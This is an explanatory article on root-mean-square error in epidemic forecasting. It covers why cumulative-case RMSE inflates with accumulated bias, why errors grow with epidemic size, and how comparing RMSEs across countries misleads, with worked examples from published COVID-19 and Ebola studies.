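# Root-mean-square error in epidemic forecasting, and how to compare accuracy between countries with very different case totals

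## What does RMSE measure when the forecast is a running total of cases?

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) measures how far a set of forecasts fell from the values that followed. It is in the same units as the data, so an RMSE of 500 cases means, roughly, that the forecasts typically missed by 500 cases. Meteorologists and climate researchers have long used it. In *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting*, Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field's methods papers and found that RMSE and the related mean absolute error were the usual choice for judging forecasts of future case numbers.

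RMSE is awkward for comparing countries because an error counted in cases tends to be larger where the epidemic is larger. A less familiar problem is that RMSE also depends on whether the forecast is for new cases, the number reported in one day or week, or cumulative cases, the running total since the count began. Health authorities publish both series, and the two contain the same information, yet the same forecast can have an RMSE of 100 on new cases and 851 on the total. Rodríguez and colleagues note that several papers from the first months of COVID-19 forecast the total. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) later preferred new cases in its dashboards and evaluations.

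### Errors and three ways to average them

The forecast date is the last day for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon is how far ahead of that date the forecast is for. RMSE measures the accuracy of point forecasts, which give a single number for each future day or week without saying how uncertain it is. The error is the forecast minus the number later reported, so it is positive when the forecast was too high. Many textbooks subtract the other way round, which changes only the sign.

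One error says little, so evaluators average many. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, distinguish two ways to collect them: take one forecast date and look at several horizons, or take many forecast dates and look always at the same horizon. Either way the result is a list of *n* errors. Write $y_i$ for the reported number, $\hat{y}_i$ for the forecast and $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ for the error. The mean absolute error (MAE), the RMSE and the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) are then

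$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |e_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2} \qquad \text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|e_i|}{y_i}$$

MAE is the average size of the errors. RMSE squares each error, averages the squares and takes the root, which brings the result back into cases. MAPE divides each error by the number reported that day before averaging, and comes out in per cent. Here are five days of invented new cases, with one large miss at the end:

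| Day | Reported | Forecast | Error | Squared error | Error in % of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 110 | +10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 190 | −10 | 100 | 5 |
| 3 | 250 | 260 | +10 | 100 | 4 |
| 4 | 400 | 390 | −10 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 500 | 600 | +100 | 10,000 | 20 |

The absolute errors add up to 140, so the MAE is 28 cases. The squared errors add up to 10,400, so their mean is 2,080 and the RMSE is 45.6 cases. The percentage errors average 8.3%, which is the MAPE. Without the fifth day, the RMSE and MAE would both be 10 cases. The fifth day's miss of 100 cases counts only twice as much in the MAPE as the first day's miss of 10, because the MAPE divides each error by the number of people who fell ill that day, which was 500 on the fifth day and 100 on the first. That number may not be the right divisor.

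### Why a few large misses dominate

In this example, the fifth day accounts for 71% of the sum of absolute errors and 96% of the sum of squared errors. An error ten times as large adds ten times as much to the MAE, but a hundred times as much to the mean squared error, whose square root is the RMSE.

Two identities make the effect exact. Let $b$ be the mean error, which statisticians call the bias. Each error is $b$ plus a deviation from $b$, and the deviations average zero. When one squares this sum and averages, the cross term therefore vanishes, and what remains is

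$$\text{RMSE}^2 = b^2 + \text{variance of the errors}.$$

In the example, the bias is +20 cases and the variance of the errors is 1,680, so the squared bias (400) plus the variance equals the mean squared error of 2,080 found above. A forecast with no bias has an RMSE equal to the standard deviation of its errors. F4SG's *Forecast Quality* (2026), a set of slides for a forecasting workshop in Kigali, gives a practical reason to keep bias and variance separate: a forecast that is always too low leads to repeated stock shortages, while scattered errors with the same RMSE do not. RMSE alone does not distinguish between these cases, so a report should also give the mean error.

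The other identity comes from a 2017 conference abstract on ocean forecasts, *Mean absolute error and root mean square error*. It splits the same quantity differently:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{MAE}^2 + \text{variance of the absolute errors}.$$

With the numbers above, 784 + 1,296 is again 2,080. RMSE is therefore never smaller than MAE, and equals it only when all the misses are the same size. Comparing the two is a quick way to check a published table for outliers. *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2017) compared six ways of predicting the peak of the 2013–14 influenza season in one region of the United States. The weakest had an MAE of 4,992 cases and an RMSE of 9,839, so at least one of its predictions must have missed by more than 9,800 cases.

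Whether large misses deserve the extra weight RMSE gives them depends on how the errors are distributed. In *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, Hodson (2022) reviews a two-century-old debate and concludes that neither measure is inherently better. If errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the model with the smallest RMSE is also the most probable one given the data. If they instead follow the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values, the most probable model is the one with the smallest MAE. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved in 1920 that squared errors are the best choice in the normal case, but he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often did better in practice, because real observations usually include some outliers.

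RMSE and mean absolute error (MAE) also favour different forecasts. Suppose an outbreak has a 90% chance of bringing 100 cases next week and a 10% chance of bringing 1,100, so the mean is 200 and the median is 100. Over many such weeks, a forecaster who always predicts 200 has an RMSE of 300 and an MAE of 180, while one who always predicts 100 has an RMSE of 316 and an MAE of 100. Predicting the mean minimises RMSE, whereas predicting the median minimises MAE, and the two predictions can differ widely in epidemics because cases occasionally surge.

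### How daily errors add up in a total

Let $C_0$ be the total on the forecast date. The total $h$ days later is $C_0$ plus the new cases of those $h$ days, and the forecast of that total is $C_0$ plus the forecast new cases. The starting total is the same in both and drops out of the difference. What is left is the sum of the daily errors:

$$E_h = e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_h.$$

If a forecast of daily new cases is 100 too high on each of 14 days, its RMSE is 100 cases. The errors add up in the running total, which is 100 too high on day 1, 200 on day 2 and 1,400 on day 14. The mean of the squares of 1 to 14 is 72.5, whose square root is 8.51, so the RMSE on the total is 851 cases. A constant daily error of $b$ over $H$ days gives an RMSE on the total of $|b|\sqrt{(H+1)(2H+1)/6}$, which grows almost in proportion to $H$ over long periods.

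Errors with no common direction build up more slowly. If the daily errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, the variance of their sum on day $h$ is $hs^2$. The average of this variance over 14 days is $7.5s^2$, so the RMSE on the total is about $2.7s$. If the errors alternate in sign, each one largely cancels the one before. The table compares four forecasters who all have an RMSE of 100 on new cases over 14 days. The row for independent errors shows the figures expected over many repetitions.

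| Daily errors | RMSE on the total | Error in the total on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| +100 every day | 851 | 1,400 |
| +100 for a week, then −100 for a week | 406 | 0 |
| Independent, standard deviation 100 | about 274 | typically about 374 |
| +100 and −100 on alternate days | 71 | 0 |

The range from 71 to 851 shows that the RMSE on a running total is sensitive mostly to persistent bias. That can be useful to a planner ordering two weeks of test kits, who needs the sum to be right and may not care which day the cases arrive. But a hospital that staffs its wards day by day needs accurate daily forecasts, and the forecaster in the second row was wrong by 100 cases every day, even though the total was exactly right on day 14.

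The timing of an error also affects RMSE. In a 14-day forecast, an error of 100 cases on day 1, with new cases on every other day forecast exactly, stays in all 14 running totals and produces an RMSE of 100. The same error on day 14 enters only one total and produces an RMSE of 27. If RMSE is calculated on daily new cases instead, it is 27 either way. An evaluator who averages over the running totals of one forecast therefore gives the most weight to errors in the first days after the forecast date, probably without intending to.

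This inflation does not occur when the evaluator fixes the horizon and varies the forecast date. One day ahead, the error in the total equals the error in that day's new cases, so the two RMSEs are identical. Seven days ahead, the error in the total equals the error in the forecast of that week's new cases. An RMSE on cumulative cases is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the horizon and the averaging method.

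### Why a cumulative forecast looks close

A cumulative curve starts from a known base and, apart from corrections, only rises. Both facts make a plotted forecast look good. If a country has had one million cases and is adding 1,000 a day, a forecaster who predicts 2,000 a day is wrong by 100%. But after two weeks the true total is 1,014,000 and the forecast total is 1,028,000, a difference of 1.4%, which is about the thickness of the line on a graph that starts at zero. A forecaster who predicts no new cases at all is 1.4% too low and looks just as good.

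In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticize papers that present plots of forecasts against actual values as "proof" that a method works. They show that on many series the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value, also follows the data closely, because it is the same curve shifted by one step. A running total is an extreme case because one more day changes it so little.

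In *Prediction and analysis of COVID-19 daily new cases and cumulative cases*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained several models on figures from May 2020 to November 2021 for the United States, Brazil and India, then forecast new and cumulative cases for 30 days in December 2021. For the United States, Prophet, a program from Facebook that splits a series into a trend and repeating cycles, had an RMSE of 67,843 on new cases and 982,546 on cumulative cases, about 14 times as much. A constant daily error over 30 days would have made the cumulative RMSE nearly 18 times the daily one, so a factor of 14 is what one would expect from errors that are mostly in the same direction. The cumulative RMSE was about 2% of the 48 million cases the country had reported by the end of November, while the daily RMSE was more than four fifths of the average daily count in the training period.

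For Brazil, Prophet's RMSE was 5,433 on new cases and 985,393 on the total, which is 181 times as large. Over 30 days, daily errors that build up from a correct starting total can raise the RMSE by a factor of at most 22, so summing cannot explain the gap. It arose because Wang and colleagues fitted Prophet separately to the two series, and its forecast of the total was therefore not the sum of its daily forecasts. Either the curve fitted to the total was already well off the last reported figure on the forecast date, or it implied daily counts with an RMSE above 45,000, in a country that had averaged 38,000 new cases a day. The error was still only 4.5% of Brazil's total, so a reader who saw only the cumulative forecast would have had little reason for alarm.

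Goodness-of-fit statistics mislead in the same way. For the United States, a standard time-series model called ARIMA had an R² of 0.97 on the December totals, where 1 is a perfect match, even though its RMSE was 1.15 million cases. Its seasonal variant had an R² of 0.38 on new cases. The high values for totals probably come from their steady rise, because any two curves that climb through the same month correlate strongly. Wang and colleagues attribute them to the size of the totals, tens of millions of cases, but that can't be quite right, because multiplying forecasts and observations by the same factor doesn't change R².

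Forecasting methods can predict a falling total, even though a running total of cases should only rise. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied ARIMA to South Korea's cumulative cases in *Forecasting COVID-19 Confirmed Cases Using Empirical Data Analysis in Korea*. ARIMA usually works on the differences between successive values, which for a running total are the new cases. With one round of differencing, the predicted totals gradually fell or even dropped below zero, which the team called a contradiction. The predicted totals rose when the team used two rounds. A falling total is a forecast of negative new cases, which would be obvious in a daily series. Subtracting each day's forecast total from the next day's is an easy way to check any cumulative forecast for this problem.

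### When the reported total changes afterwards

So far the starting total has been fixed, but in practice authorities correct it because laboratories report late and clerks find duplicates. If a health ministry discovers 5,000 old cases after the forecast date and assigns them to the days they occurred, all before that date, every later total rises by 5,000. A forecaster who predicted each day's new cases exactly would then have an RMSE of zero on new cases but 5,000 on the total. The remedy is to measure both series as growth since the forecast date, by subtracting the forecaster's starting total from the forecast and the revised total for the same day from the revised data. The only remaining error is then the sum of the daily errors.

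Many authorities instead add such a backlog to the day on which they announce it. If that is day 8 of 14, an otherwise perfect forecast has an RMSE of 1,336 on new cases, all from the error on that day. Its RMSE on the total is 3,536, because the forecast total stays 5,000 too low throughout the second week. Subtraction doesn't correct this, so the evaluator has to find the backlog and either move it or leave that day out. Deleting duplicate records can also make the total fall, which gives a negative count of new cases for that day.

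The version of the data used in a study can affect how models are rated. Rodríguez and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on revised figures were assessed differently from models given only the figures available at the time. They describe a stricter procedure called simulated real-time forecasting, in which the model receives the data as they stood on the forecast date and the evaluator compares its output with the later, corrected series.

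### Fitting a model to totals is a separate problem

Before making a forecast, a modeller chooses parameters that bring the model's curve close to past data. This fitting, like the later scoring, can use either new or cumulative cases. A close fit does not guarantee a good forecast. Near the peak of South Korea's first wave, Lee and colleagues' best model had an RMSE of 41 cases on the data it was fitted to. The best of their forecasts from those few days had squared errors that summed to 138 million over the next two weeks, which is an RMSE of about 3,100 on cumulative cases.

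Running totals also violate an assumption of least squares, the usual method for fitting models. Least squares picks the parameters that minimise the sum of squared errors, and its estimates of uncertainty assume that the errors are independent. In a running total they are not, because a miscount in week 3 is still there in week 30. *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Ebola Virus Disease at Sub-National Level* (2016) reports that most models of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, especially the early ones, were nevertheless fitted to totals. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (2014), for example, projected Liberia's outbreak by fitting S-shaped growth curves to cumulative cases, and reported that the predictions aligned well with the latest figures. Agreement with counts of new cases would have been stronger evidence.

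King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, used simulations to test the effect of fitting a model to running totals. They generated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, using a model that included chance. They then fitted a model without chance to each outbreak, once using weekly new cases and once using the running total, and compared the estimated basic reproduction number (the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune) with the true value they had set. On average, both fits came close to the true value, but they differed in their confidence intervals. When the model was fitted to totals, intervals that should have contained the true value 99% of the time did so only about 25% of the time.

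King and colleagues give three reasons why forecasts from such a fit are overconfident. The method treats dependent errors as independent, which overstates the amount of evidence. Accumulation smooths the data, so the fit greatly underestimates the noise in reporting. The deterministic model also leaves out chance events in the epidemic itself, so its uncertainty hardly grows with the horizon. This third problem is unrelated to the use of totals. Their simulation isolates the effect of accumulation because only the data differed. With real data from Sierra Leone, they compared a deterministic model fitted to totals with a stochastic model fitted to weekly counts, so the stochastic model's much wider forecast range does not measure the effect of accumulation alone.

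Published Ebola estimates show the same pattern as the simulation. According to the review *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* (2015), the median confidence interval for the reproduction number was about 85% narrower in 11 models that used cumulative counts than in 5 that used weekly or similar data. The comparison covers only 16 models, which also differed in other ways.

King and colleagues advise never fitting models to cumulative data. Where authorities publish only totals, modellers can calculate new cases by subtracting each total from the next. *Temporal Variations in the Effective Reproduction Number* (2014) did this for Ebola, where updates came two to nine days apart, and divided each increase by the number of days since the previous update.

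The advice applies to fitting a model, not to scoring its forecasts. A modeller can properly fit new cases, add up the forecasts and report the RMSE of the total, because calculating an RMSE does not require the errors to be independent. However, fourteen daily errors in a running total are far from fourteen independent pieces of evidence. Even if the errors in daily new cases are independent, the errors in the totals for days 13 and 14 have a correlation of 0.96. A modeller who tunes a model to minimise its RMSE on past totals is also fitting cumulative cases by least squares, which produces the false precision that King and colleagues found.

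## Why does the error grow with the size of the epidemic?

RMSE grows with the size of the epidemic mainly because forecasters' mistakes are roughly proportional to the number of cases. A forecast that is 10% too high is off by 100 cases when there are 1,000, and by 100,000 when there are a million. Percentage errors tend to be a little smaller in large epidemics, so RMSE grows somewhat more slowly than the number of cases. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) measured this in European forecasts of COVID-19 in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Their figures imply that when the expected count was 100 times as large, the error was about 57 times as large.

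### Multiplying every number by the same factor

Suppose one multiplies every forecast and every observation by the same positive number $k$. Each error becomes $k\hat{y}_i - ky_i = ke_i$, and therefore

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum |ke_i| = k \cdot \text{MAE} \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum (ke_i)^2 = k^2 \cdot \text{MSE} \qquad \sqrt{k^2 \cdot \text{MSE}} = k \cdot \text{RMSE},$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. Statisticians call such measures scale-dependent. MAPE is not one of them, because $k$ cancels when one divides $ke_i$ by $ky_i$. If every number in the five-day example above were 1,000 times as large, the MAE would rise from 28 to 28,000 cases, the RMSE from 45.6 to 45,600 and the MSE from 2,080 to 2.08 billion, while the MAPE would stay at 8.3%.

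This scaling does not change the ranking of models that forecast the same series, because every model's RMSE changes by the same factor. It does matter when comparing errors across different series. The proof, however, applies only if one country's forecasts and case counts are all the same multiple of another's, which is never true of real countries. How closely real errors follow the rule depends on how predictable the additional cases are.

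### Where a large count comes from

Case totals differ enormously between places. Blasius (2020), in *Power-law distribution in the number of confirmed COVID-19 cases*, found that early in the pandemic the totals of countries, and those of US counties, ranged over five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. Population explains only part of such differences, because a count of new cases is a product of three numbers:

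$$\text{reported new cases} = \text{population} \times \text{new infections per person} \times \text{share of infections detected}.$$

Cases can rise faster than population. Cruz, Enquist and Burger (2025), in *Scaling COVID-19 rates with population size in the United States*, fitted cumulative cases in each county to a power of its population. In July 2020 the exponent reached 1.25, so a county with ten times as many people had about 18 times as many cases. In the later waves it peaked between 1.06 and 1.19. They suggest that this happens because people in large, dense populations have more contacts. However, an earlier study that they cite found an exponent of one or less in Brazil during the first four months.

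Infections per person varied widely too. In *Estimating global, regional, and national daily and cumulative infections with SARS-CoV-2*, Barber, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) estimated that by mid-November 2021, in 40 countries and territories, more than 70% of the population had caught the virus at least once, while in 39 others less than 20% had.

Within one country, infections per person also change with the phase of the epidemic. Bosse and colleagues scored two-week-ahead forecasts for Germany with the weighted interval score (WIS), which extends absolute error to quantile forecasts, and found that the scores tended to rise and fall with the number of cases. The phase matters even for forecasts of the running total, because past cases add no error unless the authorities revise them. A country with ten million past cases and a quiet epidemic can therefore have a smaller RMSE than one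 with 100,000 past cases and a new wave.

The share of infections that a country detects can matter as much as the other factors. *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing* estimates that countries detected between 1.2% and 66.8% of infections up to early June 2020, with Australia the highest. Two countries with the same number of infections could therefore have reported counts that differed 56-fold. The model behind these estimates agreed only moderately with earlier ones, but *Estimating the SARS-CoV2 infections detection rate and cumulative incidence* also reports a wide range, from 4.2% to 43.9%, within the World Health Organization's African region.

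Suppose two countries each have 100,000 new infections a day, but one detects 60% of them and the other 3%. If both forecasts of detected cases are 10% too high, the error is 6,000 cases a day in the first country and 300 in the second. A country can therefore have a low RMSE because its testing misses most infections. A change in the detected share during the forecast period can add further error, because a sudden expansion of testing looks like growth in the epidemic.

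### The same mistake about growth

Epidemics grow by multiplication, because each infected person infects others. If new cases grow at an average daily rate $r$, their number after $t$ days is $y_0 e^{rt}$, where $y_0$ is the number on the forecast date. A forecaster who puts the rate at $r + \varepsilon$ instead will predict

$$\frac{\hat{y}_t}{y_t} = \frac{y_0 e^{(r+\varepsilon)t}}{y_0 e^{rt}} = e^{\varepsilon t}$$

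times the true number. The starting number cancels, so the same mistake about growth causes the same percentage error in an epidemic of any size.

If a forecaster overestimates daily growth by 0.02 for 14 days, the ratio of the forecast to the true number is $e^{0.28} = 1.32$, so the forecast is about 32% too high. That is an error of about 320 cases if the true number on day 14 is 1,000, and about 320,000 if it is a million, even though the mistake in the growth rate is the same. The percentage error also grows with the horizon, from 15% after one week to 75% after four.

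Underestimating the growth rate produces a smaller error than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true number after 14 days is 1,000 cases, a daily growth rate that is 0.02 too low gives a forecast about 240 cases (24%) too low, while one that is 0.02 too high gives a forecast about 320 cases too high. Bosse and colleagues show that the smaller error is always $e^{-\varepsilon t}$ times the larger, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error in the growth rate and $t$ is the forecast horizon. Absolute error therefore penalises underestimates of growth less than overestimates, and the difference increases with the horizon.

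For the same reason, the RMSE within a single country depends mostly on errors at the peak. If a forecaster makes this 32% error every week, for ten weeks with 500 new cases a day and ten weeks with 50,000, the errors are about 160 and 16,000 cases a day. The ten quiet weeks then contribute about one part in 10,000 to the sum of squares, so the RMSE for the whole period is almost unaffected by how well the forecaster did before the wave began.

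### How uncertainty grows with the expected count

Even a forecaster who knows the exact growth rate will still make errors, because chance affects how many people fall ill. The lowest RMSE such a forecaster can expect is the standard deviation of the case count, which grows with the epidemic.

If people fall ill independently of one another, each with a small probability, the count follows a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. A hundredfold increase in expected cases increases the standard deviation only tenfold. With a million expected cases, the standard deviation would be 1,000, or 0.1% of the mean.

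Real counts vary much more than this, because infections cluster and nobody knows the underlying rate exactly. Suppose the forecaster expects $\mu$ cases but the true rate is $\mu G$, where $G$ is a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance $v$. For a given $G$, the count has a Poisson variance of $\mu G$, which averages $\mu$. The rate itself has a variance of $v\mu^2$. The two add up:

$$\text{variance} = \mu + v\mu^2.$$

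The negative binomial distribution, a common model for case counts, has this variance, and statisticians usually write $v$ as $1/\theta$. For small counts, the first term dominates and the standard deviation grows as the square root of the mean. For large counts, the second term dominates and the standard deviation is nearly $\sqrt{v}\,\mu$, a fixed percentage of the mean. Bosse and colleagues used $\theta = 10$ in a simulation, and the table shows the standard deviations for that value.

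| Expected cases | Poisson | In % of expected | Negative binomial, θ = 10 | In % of expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 32 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 33 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2 | 318 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 3,164 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 0.3 | 31,624 | 32 |

The choice of 10 is plausible, because a forecaster whose estimate of daily growth is typically off by about 0.022 would have the same 32% uncertainty after two weeks. More data on individual cases would not reduce it, because in a large epidemic nearly all of the uncertainty is about the rate.

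Ecologists found a similar relationship, called Taylor's law, in counts of insects and other organisms. The variance is roughly proportional to the mean raised to some power $b$. As *Chagas disease vector control and Taylor's law* explains, $b$ is 1 for purely random counts and can be higher for clustered ones. The standard deviation grows as the mean to the power $b/2$, so it grows with the square root of the mean when $b = 1$ and in proportion to the mean when $b = 2$.

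Exponents between 1 and 2 are common in practice. *Scaling laws in complex component systems as consequences of heterogeneous sampling* (2026) attributes them to a transition from small samples, where sampling noise dominates, to large ones, where variation in the underlying rates dominates, so the exponent rises towards 2 as counts grow. The paper covers complex systems in general rather than epidemics, but the negative binomial's exponent also rises with the mean, so no single exponent is right for every size of epidemic. With $\theta = 10$, for example, the standard deviation grows locally as the mean to the power 0.75 at 10 expected cases and 0.95 at 100.

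### How fast errors grew in European forecasts

Theory thus puts the exponent somewhere between 0.5 and 1. To find where real forecasts fall, Bosse and colleagues used weekly forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected predictions from many research teams. After removing some obviously erroneous forecasts, they fitted

$$\log(\text{WIS}) = \alpha + \beta \log(\text{median forecast}),$$

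which is the same as saying that WIS is proportional to the median forecast raised to the power $\beta$. The exponent is informative about RMSE too. If a forecaster's predictive distribution is correct and roughly normal, the expected WIS is about 0.56 times its standard deviation, the MAE is 0.80 times and the RMSE equals it, so all three grow at the same rate.

The exponent was between 0.83 and 0.89 at every horizon for both cases and deaths. The columns on the right show what each exponent implies for a target 100 times as large.

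| Horizon | β, cases | β, deaths | Error if 100 times as many cases | Error if 100 times as many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.876 | 0.832 | 56 times | 46 times |
| 2 weeks | 0.877 | 0.867 | 57 times | 54 times |
| 3 weeks | 0.855 | 0.885 | 51 times | 59 times |
| 4 weeks | 0.837 | 0.891 | 47 times | 61 times |

For two-week forecasts of cases, the fitted line gives a typical WIS of about 335 when the median forecast is 1,000 (34% of the forecast) and about 19,000 when it is 100,000 (19%). The larger error is therefore about 57 times the smaller. It would be 10 times the smaller under pure Poisson variation, and 100 times if error were strictly proportional to the forecast.

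The exponent for deaths rises with the forecast horizon, as expected if chance variation matters less and errors about growth matter more further ahead. But the exponent for cases falls after the second week, which the simple model above does not predict. The regression also pools data from different countries and different phases of the epidemic, so 0.877 reflects both kinds of variation. Comparing only countries, or only the weeks of one country's epidemic, might give a different value.

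### Dividing by size overcorrects

Dividing each country's error by its number of cases removes most of the effect of size, but it overcorrects and somewhat favours large countries. If errors grow as the count to the power 0.877, the error divided by the count is proportional to the count to the power −0.123. The ratio is then 43% lower for a target 100 times as large, even when the forecast is no better than usual for a target of that size.

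Forecasts from the United States show the same tendency. White and León (2026), in *Forecastability of infectious disease time series*, examined forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza hospital admissions for individual states and the whole country. They took logarithms first, which makes the errors approximately relative, and these errors generally fell as population rose. For COVID-19 admissions in the 2022–23 season, the relative weighted interval score (WIS) of the combined forecast ranged from about 26% in Idaho, whose series was among the least regular, to 14% for the whole country.

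Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2025) examined case forecasts by 36 teams for 3,067 US counties in *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*. They scored the quantiles of each forecast, divided the result by the county's population and compared counties with similar age structure and health. Errors were 6.5% higher in small towns and rural counties than in large metropolitan areas, and 2.7% higher in small and medium-sized cities. These percentages refer to the square root of the score, so the differences in the score itself are about twice as large. Cruz and colleagues found more cases per person in larger counties, which by itself would make errors per person higher there, the opposite of this result. Size may not fully explain the difference, since rural counties also tested less.

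White and León attribute this to aggregation, since adding up more people gives a clearer signal. They scored the regularity of each series from 0% (pure noise) to 100% (a perfect wave), and admissions scored higher in larger populations. The link with population was much less consistent when they used the percentage of emergency visits instead of a count, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from aggregation rather than from how the disease spreads in large places.

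A simple calculation shows how aggregation could produce exponents like those in Europe. Divide a country into $n$ regions of equal size, each with a forecast error of standard deviation $s$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the errors of any two regions. The national error then has a standard deviation of

$$s\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}.$$

If a country has 100 regions, the national error is 10 times the regional error when the regions' errors are independent, and 100 times when they are identical. With a correlation of 0.3 between regions, the national error is 55 times the regional error, close to the figure from the European regression. Errors from local surprises partly cancel across a large country, but a new variant or a national lockdown causes forecast errors in every region at once.

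Dividing the error by the count raised to the power 0.877, instead of by the count itself, would remove the average effect of size in the European data. However, the exponent comes from one disease, one continent and one group of forecasters. It would also overcorrect for very small counts, where the error grows more like the square root of the count.

### When the same relative mistake costs more

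Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, consider a small mistake that is a fixed fraction of the outcome's natural spread, such as a forecast whose centre is off by a tenth of a standard deviation. They call a measure locally scale invariant if such a mistake worsens the expected score by the same amount whether the spread is large or small.

Neither MAE nor mean squared error has this property. The effect of a mistake grows in proportion to the spread for MAE, and in proportion to its square for mean squared error. The second result follows from the split of mean squared error into squared bias and variance. If the outcome has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a forecast of $\mu + t\sigma$ has a bias of $t\sigma$, which adds $t^2\sigma^2$. For a normal distribution, a forecast that is off by a tenth of a standard deviation has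 these effects:

| Standard deviation of the outcome | Added to MAE | Added to mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 0.04 | 1 |
| 1,000 cases | 4 | 10,000 |

RMSE behaves like MAE when it is calculated separately for each country. The same mistake adds about 0.05 cases in the first row and 5 in the second. Pooling the squared errors of several countries before taking the root gives each country the same weight as in mean squared error. With the European exponent, a country with 100 times as many expected cases has a spread about 57 times as large. A mistake of the same size relative to the spread then adds about 57 times as much to MAE and over 3,200 times as much to mean squared error.

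Bolin and Wallin illustrate the consequence with two outcomes, one with ten times the standard deviation of the other. They score forecasts of both with the continuous ranked probability score, which WIS approximates and which also grows in proportion to the spread. A model that forecasts the more variable outcome better will probably have the better average score, even if it forecasts the other much worse.

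Local scale invariance requires the penalty for a mistake, relative to the best possible forecast, to stay constant across scales. It does not require every forecast to receive the same score. Bolin and Wallin considered that stricter condition and rejected it, because a measure that satisfied it would score a precise forecast no better than a vague one.

Whether an evaluator should want this depends on the purpose. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, give the example of extreme rainfall. Towns build their drains for the storms they usually get, so accuracy matters equally in wet and dry regions. Bolin and Wallin give a counterexample from disease counts, in which each county's cases follow a Poisson distribution with a mean proportional to its population. A locally scale invariant measure then removes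 the extra weight of larger counties, so each person in a small county counts for more than each person in a large one.

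## What goes wrong when RMSEs from different countries are compared or averaged?

Differences in RMSE between countries mostly reflect the sizes of their epidemics, and an average RMSE mostly reflects the errors in the largest ones. As a result, a reader may take a low RMSE to mean that a country had a good forecast, an author may present an average RMSE as typical of a country, and a forecaster may choose the model with the lowest average for use everywhere.

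One published set of results shows all three. In *A COVID-19 Pandemic Artificial Intelligence–Based System With Deep Learning Forecasting*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2021) give the errors of four models in 15 countries. They held back the last 14 days of 2020 and forecast cumulative cases for those days from the earlier data. The models were ARIMA and three neural networks: a feedforward network with a single hidden layer (FNN); a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which can have several hidden layers; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a series in order and retains information about earlier values. The averages below are calculated from their table, which lists each country separately.

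### Taking a low RMSE for a good forecast

The LSTM had an RMSE of 41,668 cases for the United States and 309 for Thailand, but its MAPE was 0.17% for the United States and 3.44% for Thailand. Thailand had the third-lowest RMSE of the 15 countries and the highest MAPE. The table shows seven of the 15. Its last column is the RMSE divided by the average number of new cases a day in December, which gives the typical error in days' worth of new cases.

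| Country | Total cases, end of 2020 | New cases a day, December | RMSE of the LSTM | MAPE | RMSE in days of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20.0 million | 205,000 | 41,668 | 0.17% | 0.2 |
| United Kingdom | 2.5 million | 27,800 | 17,735 | 0.68% | 0.6 |
| India | 10.3 million | 25,900 | 14,481 | 0.13% | 0.6 |
| South Korea | 61,800 | 875 | 343 | 0.60% | 0.4 |
| Thailand | 7,200 | 102 | 309 | 3.44% | 3.0 |
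| Australia | 28,400 | 17 | 14 | 0.04% | 0.9 |
| Taiwan | 800 | 4 | 3 | 0.38% | 0.8 |

The United States had the largest RMSE of all 15 countries, but its forecast was off by only a fifth of a day's cases, the smallest error in the group relative to daily cases. Ranking the countries by RMSE gives almost the same order as ranking them by new cases in December, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical orders). One could therefore predict the RMSE ranking almost exactly from the December case counts alone.

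Yu and colleagues contradict themselves on whether such comparisons are valid. In their results section, they call the comparison between countries "not meaningful" because the countries had different baselines based on their populations. In the discussion, they write that the values are comparable between countries with different populations. The first statement is right about RMSE, although population is not quite the right explanation. Thailand has slightly more people than the United Kingdom, but the LSTM's RMSE there was 57 times smaller because Thailand had far fewer new cases. The contradiction may come from their methods section, which lists RMSE with MAPE among the "scaled measures", although RMSE is measured in cases.

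Eltoukhy, Shaban and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics for Predicting COVID-19 Cases in Top Affected Countries*, used a neural network to predict daily new cases in 20 countries and obtained RMSEs from 7 for Algeria to 1,146 for Brazil. They correctly attributed the low values in most African and Asian countries to the low case counts there. But they also argued that the algorithm is consistent and robust because its errors are large where counts are large and small where counts are small. This doesn't follow, because a forecaster who always predicted twice the true number would produce the same pattern while being wrong by 100% in every country.

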